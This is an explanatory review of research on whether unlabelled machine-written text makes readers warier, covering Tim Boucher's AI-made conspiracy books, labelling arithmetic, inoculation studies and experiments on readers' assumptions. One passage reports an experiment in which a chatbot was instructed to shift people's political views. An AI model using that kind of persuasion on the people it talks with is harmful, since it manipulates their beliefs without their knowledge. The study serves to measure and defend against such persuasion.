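# Does unlabelled AI-written text make readers more sceptical, and should machine authorship be disclosed?

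## The claim that machine-written text makes readers warier

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text and produce new text on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to have one draft a newspaper column, a product review or a short book, and publish it under a human name. Machine-written text is text whose wording comes wholly or largely from a language model, whoever publishes it. Some publishers attach an AI label, a visible statement that AI wrote or helped write the text. Text without this label is unlabelled, or undisclosed.

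In *Better language models*, its 2019 announcement of the model GPT-2, OpenAI listed misleading news articles and automated spam among the likely misuses and concluded that the public would have to become more sceptical of what it reads online. Some argue that unlabelled machine text teaches this scepticism, because readers who keep running into obvious examples learn to be on their guard. Others reply that such text mostly spreads unreliable writing, and that publishers should simply tell readers who or what wrote it.

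### The Lost Art of Reading Project

The clearest published argument for learning by exposure appeared in December 2022 in *AI-generated content poses new risks amid newsroom layoffs* (2022), an article on the AI news site The Decoder. Its unnamed writer was a former content moderator for a large social media platform who had started the Lost Art of Reading Project, or LARP. Two details identify the founder as Tim Boucher, an artist and writer who lives in Quebec: he lists the article among his press coverage, and it sends readers who want examples to Lost Books, his publishing imprint.

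LARP used AI to generate conspiracy stories that Boucher considered harmless, and then shared them. He reasoned that web users tune out even well-meant lectures about misinformation, while newsrooms and platforms were laying off the fact-checkers who might have protected them. He thought a fake that readers caught for themselves might work better. He wanted to set off "a kind of 'immune response' feeling", so that people would say "Look how fake this is!" and enjoy having solved the puzzle. The next month, he gave written answers to a French broadcaster's fact-checker, which he posted on his blog in *France 24 follow up* (Boucher, 2023). He added there that readers would explain to one another what looked wrong, and that a warning from a peer would carry more weight than one from an outside authority.

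By February 2023 Boucher had made 67 AI-assisted titles in under seven months, he told The Creative Penn (2023), a podcast for writers. Its host, Joanna Penn, had at first turned him down because she did not want to discuss misinformation. Each title had 2,000 to 5,000 words and 40 to 100 images. One of the earliest, *Mysterious Antarctica*, described a lost civilisation under the ice and used the image generator DALL-E to show explorers finding its ruins in the 1950s. Other people copied Boucher's material and posted it on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter as real history. Reuters and France 24 contacted him to check the facts.

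Boucher did not regard this as a failure. He compared his stories to the radioactive tracers that doctors follow through a patient's body with a scanner. In his view, one could see how false stories spread by watching where the pictures went and how people cropped them or cut off the disclaimers. That may be a reasonable way to study the spread of a rumour, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone who saw the rumour became a better reader.

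LARP offers almost no evidence on this question. None of Boucher's accounts reports measuring readers' scepticism, before or after. He told The Creative Penn that when strangers reposted his images, other people would comment that they were fake and explain why, which he hoped would "inoculate a bit" against worse material. (The word comes from inoculation theory, the idea that a forewarning and a weakened, refuted example build resistance to manipulation.) Some commenters surely did this, but they may already have been sceptical, and nobody counted the people who believed the images and didn't comment. Boucher later collected about 259 negative tweets about his books by hand in *Mini-Analysis*. They show that the books annoyed people, but not that the books improved their judgement.

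Boucher told Penn that labelling was "a really good and positive thing" and has said that all the books carry disclaimers about their AI-generated content. When readers saw the material without a disclaimer, it was often because a stranger had removed it, and much of what spread was pictures rather than prose. The best-known attempt to teach wariness with machine-made fakes was therefore not a clean test of unlabelled text.

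### The reply

The simplest objection is that most readers will not notice machine-written text, and so it cannot make them warier. Boucher partly conceded this. Asked by France 24 how to spot AI content, he said that any tip would soon be out of date, and that familiar giveaways, such as badly drawn hands, would change or vanish within a year or two. His forecast has held up well for prose. In 2026 The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?* described AI-written history books, sold under an invented scholar's name, that fooled careful readers, and Literary Hub's *Why can’t human editors identify AI?* recalled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that got past its editors and many of its readers before the publisher withdrew it as largely AI-generated.

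Readers who don't notice that a text is machine-written still take in its content, which may be wrong. Boucher tried to limit the damage by sticking to what he called fun conspiracies with little potential for harm. A publisher who wants clicks or votes has no reason to be so careful. Accurate machine text is also a problem for the theory, though a less obvious one. Even if it misinforms nobody, it gives readers no errors to learn from. The historian quoted in The American Scholar's article says ruefully that one of the books "reads beautifully and is accurate".

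The most important objection is that readers who notice machine-written text may draw too broad a lesson and stop believing things they ought to believe. Suspicion here means a reader's belief that an unlabelled text is machine-written, and readers can be suspicious of any such text, including one that a person wrote. 404 Media's *Your AI use is breaking my brain* describes friends of the writer who send screenshots of flirtatious messages from people they have begun dating and wonder whether ChatGPT wrote them. The article also cites a Pew poll in which a majority of people doubted that they could tell AI-made work from human work. Suspicion that readers can't confirm is uncomfortable, and it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

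### Discernment and general distrust

Boucher told France 24 that he wanted to "encourage people to be suspicious" and that people needed help to train their "discernment". These are different aims, because readers can become more suspicious without becoming any more discerning. Much of the disagreement about machine-written text is over whether exposure to it would make readers more suspicious or more discerning.

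Discernment is the gap between how much readers believe true items and how much they believe false ones. General distrust is lower belief in both, with no gain in discernment. Suppose readers believe 70% of true items and 50% of false ones, so their discernment is 20 percentage points. If they become warier and believe only 60% of true items and 40% of false ones, they are fooled less often but also reject more true information. The gap is still 20 points, so this is general distrust. If they instead keep believing 70% of true items but only 30% of false ones, the gap doubles to 40 points and their discernment has improved.

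The harm from general distrust depends on how much of what people read is true. The last column below is based on an illustrative assumption that 90 of every 100 items are true. A verdict counts as correct when a reader believes a true item or rejects a false one.

| | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment | Correct verdicts per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 68 |
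| General distrust | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 60 |
| Better discernment | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70 |

The generally distrustful readers have become less accurate, because they reject one more false item but also nine more true ones. If half the items had been true and half false, their accuracy would not have changed.

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. Many studies of remedies for false news show people only false items, so a treatment that makes people doubt everything will look like a success, although it may do more harm than good in a world where true news far outnumbers false. Guay and colleagues recommend showing a mix of true and false items and using discernment (the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones) as the main outcome, then examining the ratings of true and false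 items separately. Boucher's commenters were reacting to fakes, so their reactions cannot show how they would have treated a genuine photograph. Guay and colleagues also allow for other goals. A researcher who thinks believing one falsehood is far worse than rejecting one truth can weight the two accordingly, if they declare the weighting in advance.

Greater trust can help readers recognise true stories but make them worse at spotting fakes. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) tested readers on true news about South Africa and on false news written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. South African participants were better than others at recognising the true stories about their country and worse at spotting the fakes, and the researchers attributed both results to a higher level of trust. Testing them on only one kind of story would have given a misleading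 picture of how well they judge news.

Readers may need less wariness than the argument for exposure assumes. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). When they erred, they were slightly more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. If that is the usual starting point, getting people to accept true news would achieve more than making them warier. However, nearly all the experiments used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already singled out. In the three papers that used fresh headlines as they appeared, people were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards believing false news. A polished machine-written column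 that no fact-checker has looked at probably resembles the fresh headlines more.

### Five steps from exposure to better judgement

For unlabelled machine text to make people better readers, five things have to happen.

1. Readers notice that something about the text is off.
2. They attribute it to a machine.
3. They carry the lesson to other texts.
4. They apply it selectively, doubting what deserves doubt and still believing what is sound.
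5. They retain it.

The evidence on machine-written text has to be tested against these steps one at a time, because an experiment or scandal that bears on one step usually doesn't settle the others. If seven in ten readers (an invented figure) passed each step, having passed the one before, only about 17% would reach the end. The whole effect can therefore be small even when every step looks fairly plausible.

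Readers can notice that prose is bad without attributing it to a machine. People wrote dull, padded prose long before language models existed, so the signs are ambiguous. Literary Hub's article quotes the author Emily Hughes, who was herself fooled by *Shy Girl*: "LLMs write like that because people write like that." A reader who blames a machine-written column on a bad columnist learns something about the columnist but nothing about machines. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and draw a false lesson by blaming a machine for a person's honest work.

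Even when a label brings about the first two steps, doubt about one text may not spread to others. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), some participants read a text about a policy that was labelled as AI-written. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy and people's interest in the policy, but it had no statistically significant effect on how much they worried about misinformation online. Worry is only a rough proxy for how people would judge the next text they read, so the result suggests, but does not establish, that doubt can stay limited to the labelled text.

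The closest evidence on whether wariness is selective comes from interventions meant to make people careful. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then asked them to rate true and false claims on a four-point scale. Among Americans, news coverage that didn't convey how limited the problem is lowered the rated accuracy of false claims by 0.14 points and of true claims by 0.13, almost the same drop for both, as general distrust would produce. Fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones, but the other treatments did not. In Poland, the same kind of news coverage made this ability worse, and in Hong Kong no treatment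 had a statistically significant effect on ratings of either kind of claim.

These results come from warnings about misinformation in general, so they bear on machine text only by analogy. They are also contested. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, raises the possibility that some of the added scepticism is an artefact of study design. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026), which re-analysed 33 experiments, found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. People can therefore learn selective wariness, at least from games and videos built to teach it, but an unlabelled article provides no such training.

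The claim looks weakest on whether the wariness lasts. When Hoes and colleagues went back to their American participants a week later, every effect, useful or harmful, had disappeared. The benefits of one-to-one teaching may not last either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether a news item was real or fake, discussed it with an AI system and then judged it again. One participant moved from 60% confidence that a genuine story about elections in Kyrgyzstan was fake to complete confidence that it was real. The conversations corrected beliefs about the items discussed but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. But readers encounter machine-written text repeatedly, which a single survey treatment cannot reproduce, so the fade within a week is stronger evidence against a lasting effect from one memorable fake than from repeated exposure.

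## Why exposure might or might not teach scepticism

### Updating on a mixed supply

Readers who come across machine-written text week after week might grow warier simply because they revise their estimate of how much of what they read is sound. Suppose that a share p of all texts is machine-written, that a machine text is reliable with probability m, and that a human text is reliable with probability h. A reader who can't tell them apart should trust any text at

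pm + (1 − p)h

which is the average reliability of everything on offer. Take h = 0.9 and m = 0.6, figures that serve only as an illustration. If 10% of texts are machine-written, the right level of trust is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87. If the share rises to 50%, it is 0.75. Human writers pay for this too. Their work is still reliable nine times in ten, but readers now give it 0.75, the same as machine text that deserves 0.6.

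The loss of trust equals p(h − m), so it depends on machine text being less reliable than human text. If a model writes as accurately as people do, readers have no reason to become warier as its output spreads, and if it writes more accurately, they should become more trusting. m also varies between publishers, such as a newsroom that checks its drafts and a site that publishes thousands of articles without checking them, even if both use the same model.

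In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, which *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarises, some proportion of the cars are bad, buyers cannot tell which, and the whole trade suffers. Dealers with good cars therefore look for ways to signal quality. Careful writers can similarly build a reputation, and trusted outlets might even gain when fakes are common. Without such a signal, readers suspect everyone. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, reports that buyers on Amazon can suspect any title because they cannot verify where a book came from.

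Lower trust can still be useful, because it can make readers act on doubts they would otherwise ignore. Suppose a warning sign, such as a missing source, appears in 80% of unreliable texts and 20% of reliable ones. If 87 texts in 100 are reliable, a text with the sign still has about a 63% chance of being reliable. A reader will then be right most often by ignoring the sign and believing every text, which gives 87 correct verdicts. If only 75 in 100 are reliable, the chance falls to 43%. Believing every text then gives 75 correct verdicts, while rejecting texts with the sign gives 80, because the reader rejects 20 of the 25 unreliable texts and only 15 reliable ones.

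This reader's discernment has risen from zero to 60 points, although the reader is no better at spotting warning signs. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell true from false (discrimination) from the amount of evidence a person demands before believing something (the threshold). Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that a simple gap in ratings mixes the two. Belief updating alone can only move the threshold, which is useful if readers have been too trusting for their surroundings but doesn't improve their ability to tell true from false.

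Some evidence suggests that people do adjust in this way. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports an experiment and a replication in which participants saw news feeds made up mostly of true or mostly of false headlines. They made fewer errors on the more common type and more errors, made faster, on the rarer type, so people who saw mostly false headlines became better at rejecting false ones and worse at accepting true ones. Their intuitions behaved like a running estimate of how much of the feed was true, and this estimate persisted to some degree.

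Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) got a different result in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*. They showed 2,735 Americans sets of headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. The more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news in general, but they rated individual headlines as no less accurate and became no better at telling true from false. They also became more overconfident in their ability to tell the difference. The title of the 2023 preprint had "skepticism" where the published title has "overconfidence", which suggests how hard this effect is to identify. Neither experiment tested machine-written text, and 83% is a far higher share of false headlines than people normally see.

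Outside an experiment, readers also have to estimate p, the share of texts that are machine-written. If half of all texts are machine-written but readers recognise only a fifth of those, they will put p at 10% and trust the average text at 0.87 when it deserves 0.75. Readers who have absorbed much alarming coverage could instead overestimate p, assuming 50% when the truth is 10%. Little of this matters if p is tiny, because at 2% the right level of trust falls only from 0.9 to 0.894. Philosophers have had a similar argument about deepfakes, which are fabricated videos of people doing things they never did. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) replies to the pessimist Don Fallis that deepfakes may well make false positives more likely, but that the threat to knowledge remains negligible.

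### When publishers label only some of it

Labels let readers treat human and machine text differently, which they cannot do by updating alone. If publishers label all machine text, readers can trust unlabelled text at 0.9 and labelled text at 0.6, and human writers regain the trust they had lost.

Partial labelling can lead readers to trust unlabelled text too much. Suppose that half of 100 texts are machine-written and that publishers label half of those. Of the 75 unlabelled texts, 25 are machine-written, so the right level of trust in unlabelled text is (25 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.9) / 75 = 0.8. Readers who assume that anything without a label is human-written will trust it at 0.9.

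| Share of machine text with a label | Machine share of unlabelled text | Trust that unlabelled text deserves | Excess trust if readers take it for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | None |

Although the excess shrinks as labelling spreads, having some labels isn't necessarily better than having none, because labels give readers a reason they would otherwise lack to assume that unlabelled text is human. Researchers call the extra credibility that unlabelled items gain in this way the implied truth effect, and experiments have measured it for warnings on false news. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* raises the possibility that AI labels increase trust in inaccurate unlabelled text for this reason, but it also cites research in which a misinformation label lowered trust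 in unrelated items. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether labels would raise or lower readers' trust in unlabelled text.

The sums are also based on labelled and unlabelled machine texts being equally reliable. This is optimistic, because the publishers most willing to label are probably the careful ones. If labelled machine text is reliable 80% of the time and unlabelled machine text only 40%, the average is still 60%, but unlabelled text as a whole is reliable about 73% of the time, slightly less than the 75% when nobody used labels. The effect of labelling on how far readers should trust unlabelled text therefore depends heavily on which writers have an incentive to disclose.

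### What inoculation requires

Boucher's hope that fakes would "inoculate a bit" depends on a different mechanism, in which readers learn how deception works and become better at resisting it. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who thought that people who have never heard their beliefs challenged feel secure but have no defences, like people raised in a germ-free environment.

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this on 168 University of Illinois students, using four health beliefs that almost everyone accepted, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Students who read nothing about a belief rated it 12.44 out of 15 on average. Those who read a 600-word attack on it rated it 9.94. Those who read a message refuting the attack's arguments before they read the attack rated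 it 12.16, nearly as high as those who read nothing.

But the refutation did almost nothing when the attack used arguments that the earlier message hadn't covered, and belief fell to 9.96. Adding a second message with positive reasons for the belief raised this to about 11.25. McGuire noted that other experiments had found that refutation gave some resistance to new arguments, though less than to the ones it had covered. Readers of machine-written text will rarely meet the same false claim twice, so they need a defence that also works against new claims.

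Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, describe the modern version of inoculation as a forewarning that someone may try to mislead you, a weakened example of the misleading message, and a refutation of it. They asked 2,167 people to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, then showed them different messages and asked again. The misleading message was a real petition that claimed more than 31,000 American scientists as signatories.

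Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of the scientific consensus by about 20 percentage points. A petition disputing that consensus lowered the estimates by 9 points when shown alone, and people who saw both messages ended up almost where they had started. If they read a general warning about politically motivated groups before the petition, they kept a gain of 6.5 points. The gain was 12.7 points with a detailed refutation, which noted among other things that the signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

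Later researchers tried to widen the protection by teaching the techniques of manipulation instead of refuting particular claims. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement calls these interventions technique-based, as opposed to issue-based. Roozenbeek and van der Linden built a browser game called Bad News, in which players run a fake news operation and learn six techniques, including trolling and impersonation (*Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, 2019). Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made 90-second videos that warn viewers about a technique, explain what is wrong with it and give harmless, funny examples (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022).

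In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, the videos improved recognition of these techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved people's ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by less, 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations, and the smallest of these gains was not statistically significant. The researchers also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked viewers a single question within a day. The improvement was real but small, just under the minimum they had decided in advance would be of interest.

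### What an unlabelled article leaves out

An unlabelled machine-written article comes with no forewarning or refutation. It may contain a weakened dose, but only if the writing or the argument happens to be poor. A fluent falsehood is a full dose. Readers who don't catch it are like the group in the climate experiment that saw only the petition, whose estimates moved 9 points in the wrong direction.

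Exposure to an unlabelled fake could plausibly teach scepticism to readers who catch it. Inoculation requires people to feel threatened, in the sense of recognising that their position is vulnerable. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* argues that forewarning is a common way to create this feeling but not the only one, so an absurd fake might create it without a warning. Inoculation also involves refutation, and the APA's statement distinguishes passive inoculation, which gives people the counterargument, from active inoculation, which asks them to come up with their own. A reader who works out why a picture of explorers in an Antarctic ruin can't be real is doing something close to the active kind. But inoculation programmes ask every participant to do this, whereas a fake on Facebook leaves it to readers who were already inclined to.

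Forewarning seems particularly valuable and is the easiest part to supply openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced their attitude change by 48%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference, and trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

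This looks like selective wariness, and producing it required no deception. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the notice would also make people resist a chatbot that was telling them the truth, so they have not shown that it improves discernment. The content of the notice probably matters, since knowing that a machine wrote a text tells readers little about its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) likewise reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, whereas *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that a plain statement of AI authorship left persuasion nearly unchanged.

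McGuire's experiment suggests that a later reveal could partly make up for the missing parts, because he also gave some students the refutation after the attack. Belief recovered to 12.31, about as high as when the refutation came first, if the refutation covered the same arguments as the attack, but stayed at 9.62 if it covered different ones. A reveal that explains exactly what was false can thus repair the damage, but it may not prepare readers for the next fake. The experiment also took place within a two-hour session in which the students who were due to get a refutation got it, whereas a correction to a newspaper column reaches only some of the column's readers. A reveal that only names the true author, without addressing the claims, lacks the refutation that restored belief in the experiment.

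When companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, employees who click are told about the deception at once, unlike readers of an undisclosed AI-written column. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment by Jansson and von Solms in which users who fell for a simulated email got training on the spot. Of those who reacted insecurely in the first week, 976 did not do so in the second. This is consistent with short-term learning, although some of them would have avoided the second email anyway.

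Even with every ingredient in place, it is disputed whether inoculation works. The re-analysis of 33 experiments by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues was favourable, but *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training did not change how well people could tell true from false, but made them more inclined to call things false. Feedback changed neither. Paying people to be accurate did help them tell true from false, which suggests that some readers can already judge better than they usually bother to.

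The Bad News game has fared worst. Seabrooke and colleagues report that, in all but two of the data sets in an earlier re-analysis, the game made players more inclined to call news false but no better at telling which news was false. One exception was an Indian experiment in which everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them, neither the participants' ability to tell true news from false nor their inclination to call news false changed significantly.

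People may also fail to use what they have learned when nobody is testing them. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that inoculated people recognise manipulation when a researcher asks them about it directly, but may not spot it unprompted. They found that inoculation had limited effectiveness in a feed. If training designed for this purpose has limited effect there, an unlabelled article that explains nothing is unlikely to do better.

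### Learning to spot the clumsy ones

Readers can learn unaided only from machine text that is obviously machine-written, which limits what they can learn. Seeing through a dozen clumsy articles teaches someone what clumsy machine writing looks like, but doesn't help them recognise a fluent machine-written article. It may do harm, because they may take the lack of clumsiness as a sign that a person wrote it.

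Spotting a machine-written text has the same effect as seeing a label on it, so the arithmetic is the same as for partial labelling. Suppose again that half of all texts are machine-written and that readers correctly spot the clumsier half of those. The remaining texts deserve a trust of 0.8, but a reader who wrongly believes that machine writing is always recognisable will assume they are all human-written and trust them at 0.9.

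The signs of machine authorship may also have little to do with reliability. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared unlabelled posts altered by different models. The model whose posts readers trusted less was harder to detect, and more elaborate prompts made the posts both better regarded and easier to detect. Style would therefore have been a poor way for readers to identify untrustworthy posts. A prompt can also make a post seem more credible by adding material that nobody has verified.

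Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) roughly measure the fluency problem in *Eroding the Truth-Default*. They asked people to rate news fragments from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine). Text from GPT-4 averaged 0.20, while text from six other models averaged between 0.44 and 0.58. Overall, people rated human and machine text about the same. The evidence is limited because the study had only 154 participants and used models that are now old. The newer GPT-4o also scored 0.47, so the results don't support a simple link between better models and more human-seeming text.

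Loth and colleagues are more hopeful about exposure than these numbers justify. People who said they were familiar with fake news were somewhat better at identifying who or what had written a text (a correlation of 0.35), but perhaps attentive people are both more familiar with fake news and better at identifying sources. Ratings also drifted downwards early in each session, which the researchers took as a sign that participants were learning to detect AI. But a lower rating on their scale means "more human", so the drift shows that participants were calling more of the texts human, not whether their accuracy improved.

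Pictures may mislead people in a similar way. The usual advice for spotting AI images is to look for bad hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent lighting. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) tested people on AI-made art from which the researchers had removed obvious defects, and found that people tended to credit the works they liked to human artists, whatever the source. If readers treat prose the same way, they will suspect machine writing when it bores them but not when they enjoy it.

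In two nationally representative surveys, *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* found that three in four Americans overestimated how well they could tell legitimate headlines from false ones compared with other people. On average, respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high. Overconfident respondents were also more likely to visit untrustworthy websites and to misjudge claims about current events. The surveys can't show that overconfidence caused any of this. But together with the experiment by Altay and colleagues, in which seeing more false headlines raised people's confidence without improving their judgement, they suggest that feeling harder to fool is weak evidence of being harder to fool.

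Readers would do better to learn cues that still work when a text is well written. Roozenbeek's videos have this advantage because they teach techniques, such as the false dilemma, that can be recognised in elegant prose too. Checking whether a quoted source exists also works equally well on fluent and clumsy text. An obvious fake might prompt readers to start checking sources, but it would more naturally teach them to look for whatever gave the fake away.

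### Scott Alexander's case against panic

All this assumes that people read a lot of machine-written text. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that machine propaganda would have much less influence than many people feared, and most of his reasons concerned what reaches readers. For instance, he said skilled human writers were already arguing against COVID vaccines, but most people had read few of their arguments. Media coverage and reading habits decided what people saw, so a millionfold increase in supply would change little. In the notation above, p should be the machine-written share of what people read, which may be far lower than the machine-written share of what publishers put out.

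Alexander's next reason was that people already filter strangers. Well-known writers get many messages from people trying to win them over, so they engage mainly with those whom someone they know can vouch for. Ordinary users gather in small communities with their own jargon and standards. If these filters failed, websites could require users to prove they are human or pay for accounts. He also expected fear of backlash to restrain the worst tactics, because someone who learned that an online friend of a year was a soft-drink company's bot would probably never buy the drink again.

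Some of this rested on assumptions about model quality that have not lasted. Alexander expected chatbots to argue much less well than a skilled polemicist for many years, though he put only a 45% chance on AI still being unable in 2030 to write posts as good as his better ones. He also doubted that off-the-shelf chatbots could meet the standards of a close-knit forum, and thought that people rarely changed their minds on big political questions. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, people who had received no warning moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's side after at least three exchanges with it. Part of that shift may be a statistical artefact, since the chatbot usually argued against people's initial answers and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle. But the drift would have affected warned and unwarned people alike, so the part of the shift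 that the warning removed must have been real persuasion.

The argument about attention is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well machines write, but it assumes that machine text comes from strangers. A column under a familiar byline or a novel from an established publisher has passed the filters that Alexander relied on, and readers trust it as much as they trust the name on it. The argument about backlash is limited in a similar way, since readers don't get angry about a deception they haven't discovered.

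Alexander did foresee that wariness would also make it harder for real people to reach him. He recalled nearly blocking a stranger on Facebook because her message looked like spam, then having a good conversation with her after she mentioned his blog. Once bots could write such a message too, he expected to block more people like her, though his filters would still protect him from propaganda.

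## Experiments in which readers are not told who wrote the text

Most researchers who study whether readers notice machine-written text show people a text and ask who or what wrote it. People aren't normally asked this when they open an email. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, ran two experiments to find out what readers assume when they aren't asked.

### Messages from Alex

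In the first experiment, in November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, with very little editing by the researchers. The instructions to participants did not mention AI.

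After participants read the email, Zhu and Molnar told one group nothing about how Alex had produced it, a second that Alex had written every word, a third that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and a fourth that it could be either. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers standardised the ratings, so that zero is roughly the average, and combined them into one score.

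| What participants learned | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about who wrote the email rated Alex about as kindly as people who believed Alex had written it, and the small gap was well within chance. They would probably have minded a chatbot, given how harshly the group that knew about one judged Alex, but the possibility doesn't seem to have occurred to them. Telling people that either Alex or a chatbot could have written the email lowered the rating by 0.30, which would be odd if they had already been considering this.

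Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely the "either" group thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. If unsure readers average the ratings they would give a human and a machine message, weighted by how likely they think each is, the ratings imply a probability of (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39), or about 19%, for a machine. This would mean people thought a human author about four times as likely as a chatbot, even after a reminder that chatbots exist. But they may have suspected a chatbot more than this and given Alex the benefit of the doubt because, as the researchers point out, wrongly accusing a friend can seem worse than being a little naive.

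Many participants had good reason to be suspicious, because 46% of them had used a chatbot in the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. They guessed that 42% of Americans had ever done this, and only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues. Zhu and Molnar concluded that people underestimate how common the practice is. They may be right, although people who take paid online surveys could well use chatbots more than other Americans do.

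The published version added a second experiment, described in Dolan's *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (2026). Seven months after the first, 654 new participants read a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, or a dating profile. The results were the same. Participants told nothing about the source also assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. There was no sign that Americans had become more suspicious after seven more months to get used to machine-written text, though seven months is not long.

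In his summary for The Conversation, Molnar reports that people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more sceptical of unlabelled messages than people who never used it. This seems to count further against the idea that exposure makes people wary, but using a chatbot is different from being fooled by one. Molnar told Dolan that he and Zhu were testing whether people become more sceptical only after a bad experience of their own. If so, readers would have to discover that they had been deceived before they became more sceptical.

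The experiments had important limits. The situations were hypothetical, all the participants were American, and the messages were fluent enough that little in them would have suggested a chatbot wrote them. Participants also judged the sender, not whether the message was true, and someone can think well of Alex but still check the references on Alex's job application.

### When researchers ask directly

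Readers do not do much better when asked to look for machine writing. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person or a machine had written self-descriptions found on professional, dating and home-rental sites. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, which *Is This Book AI-Generated?* likens to flipping a coin. They did poorly partly because they relied on bad cues. For example, *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that people took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, although language models can also write "I" and "my".

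Accuracy is a little higher in later results. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them machine-written, in ten genres. About 59% of the judgements were correct, and participants leaned slightly towards calling texts human. They judged about 43 texts each on average, but improved by 0.1 to 0.2% with practice, which the researchers called practically negligible.

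Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help readers recognise AI text much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written mental health advice from advice written by experts. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Researchers at Temple University found that people who used smartphones and social media more were also more likely to mistake AI text for human text. They suggested that exposure might be making machine text look normal, which would be the opposite of what Boucher hoped for, but perhaps these people read less carefully.

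Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, went further and concluded that people cannot reliably distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. Their data are too weak to support this. About 98% of their news fragments were machine-written, so if participants saw human and machine fragments in that proportion, fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements were about human text. The totals are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who each rated at least five fragments would have produced more than 5,000 judgements.

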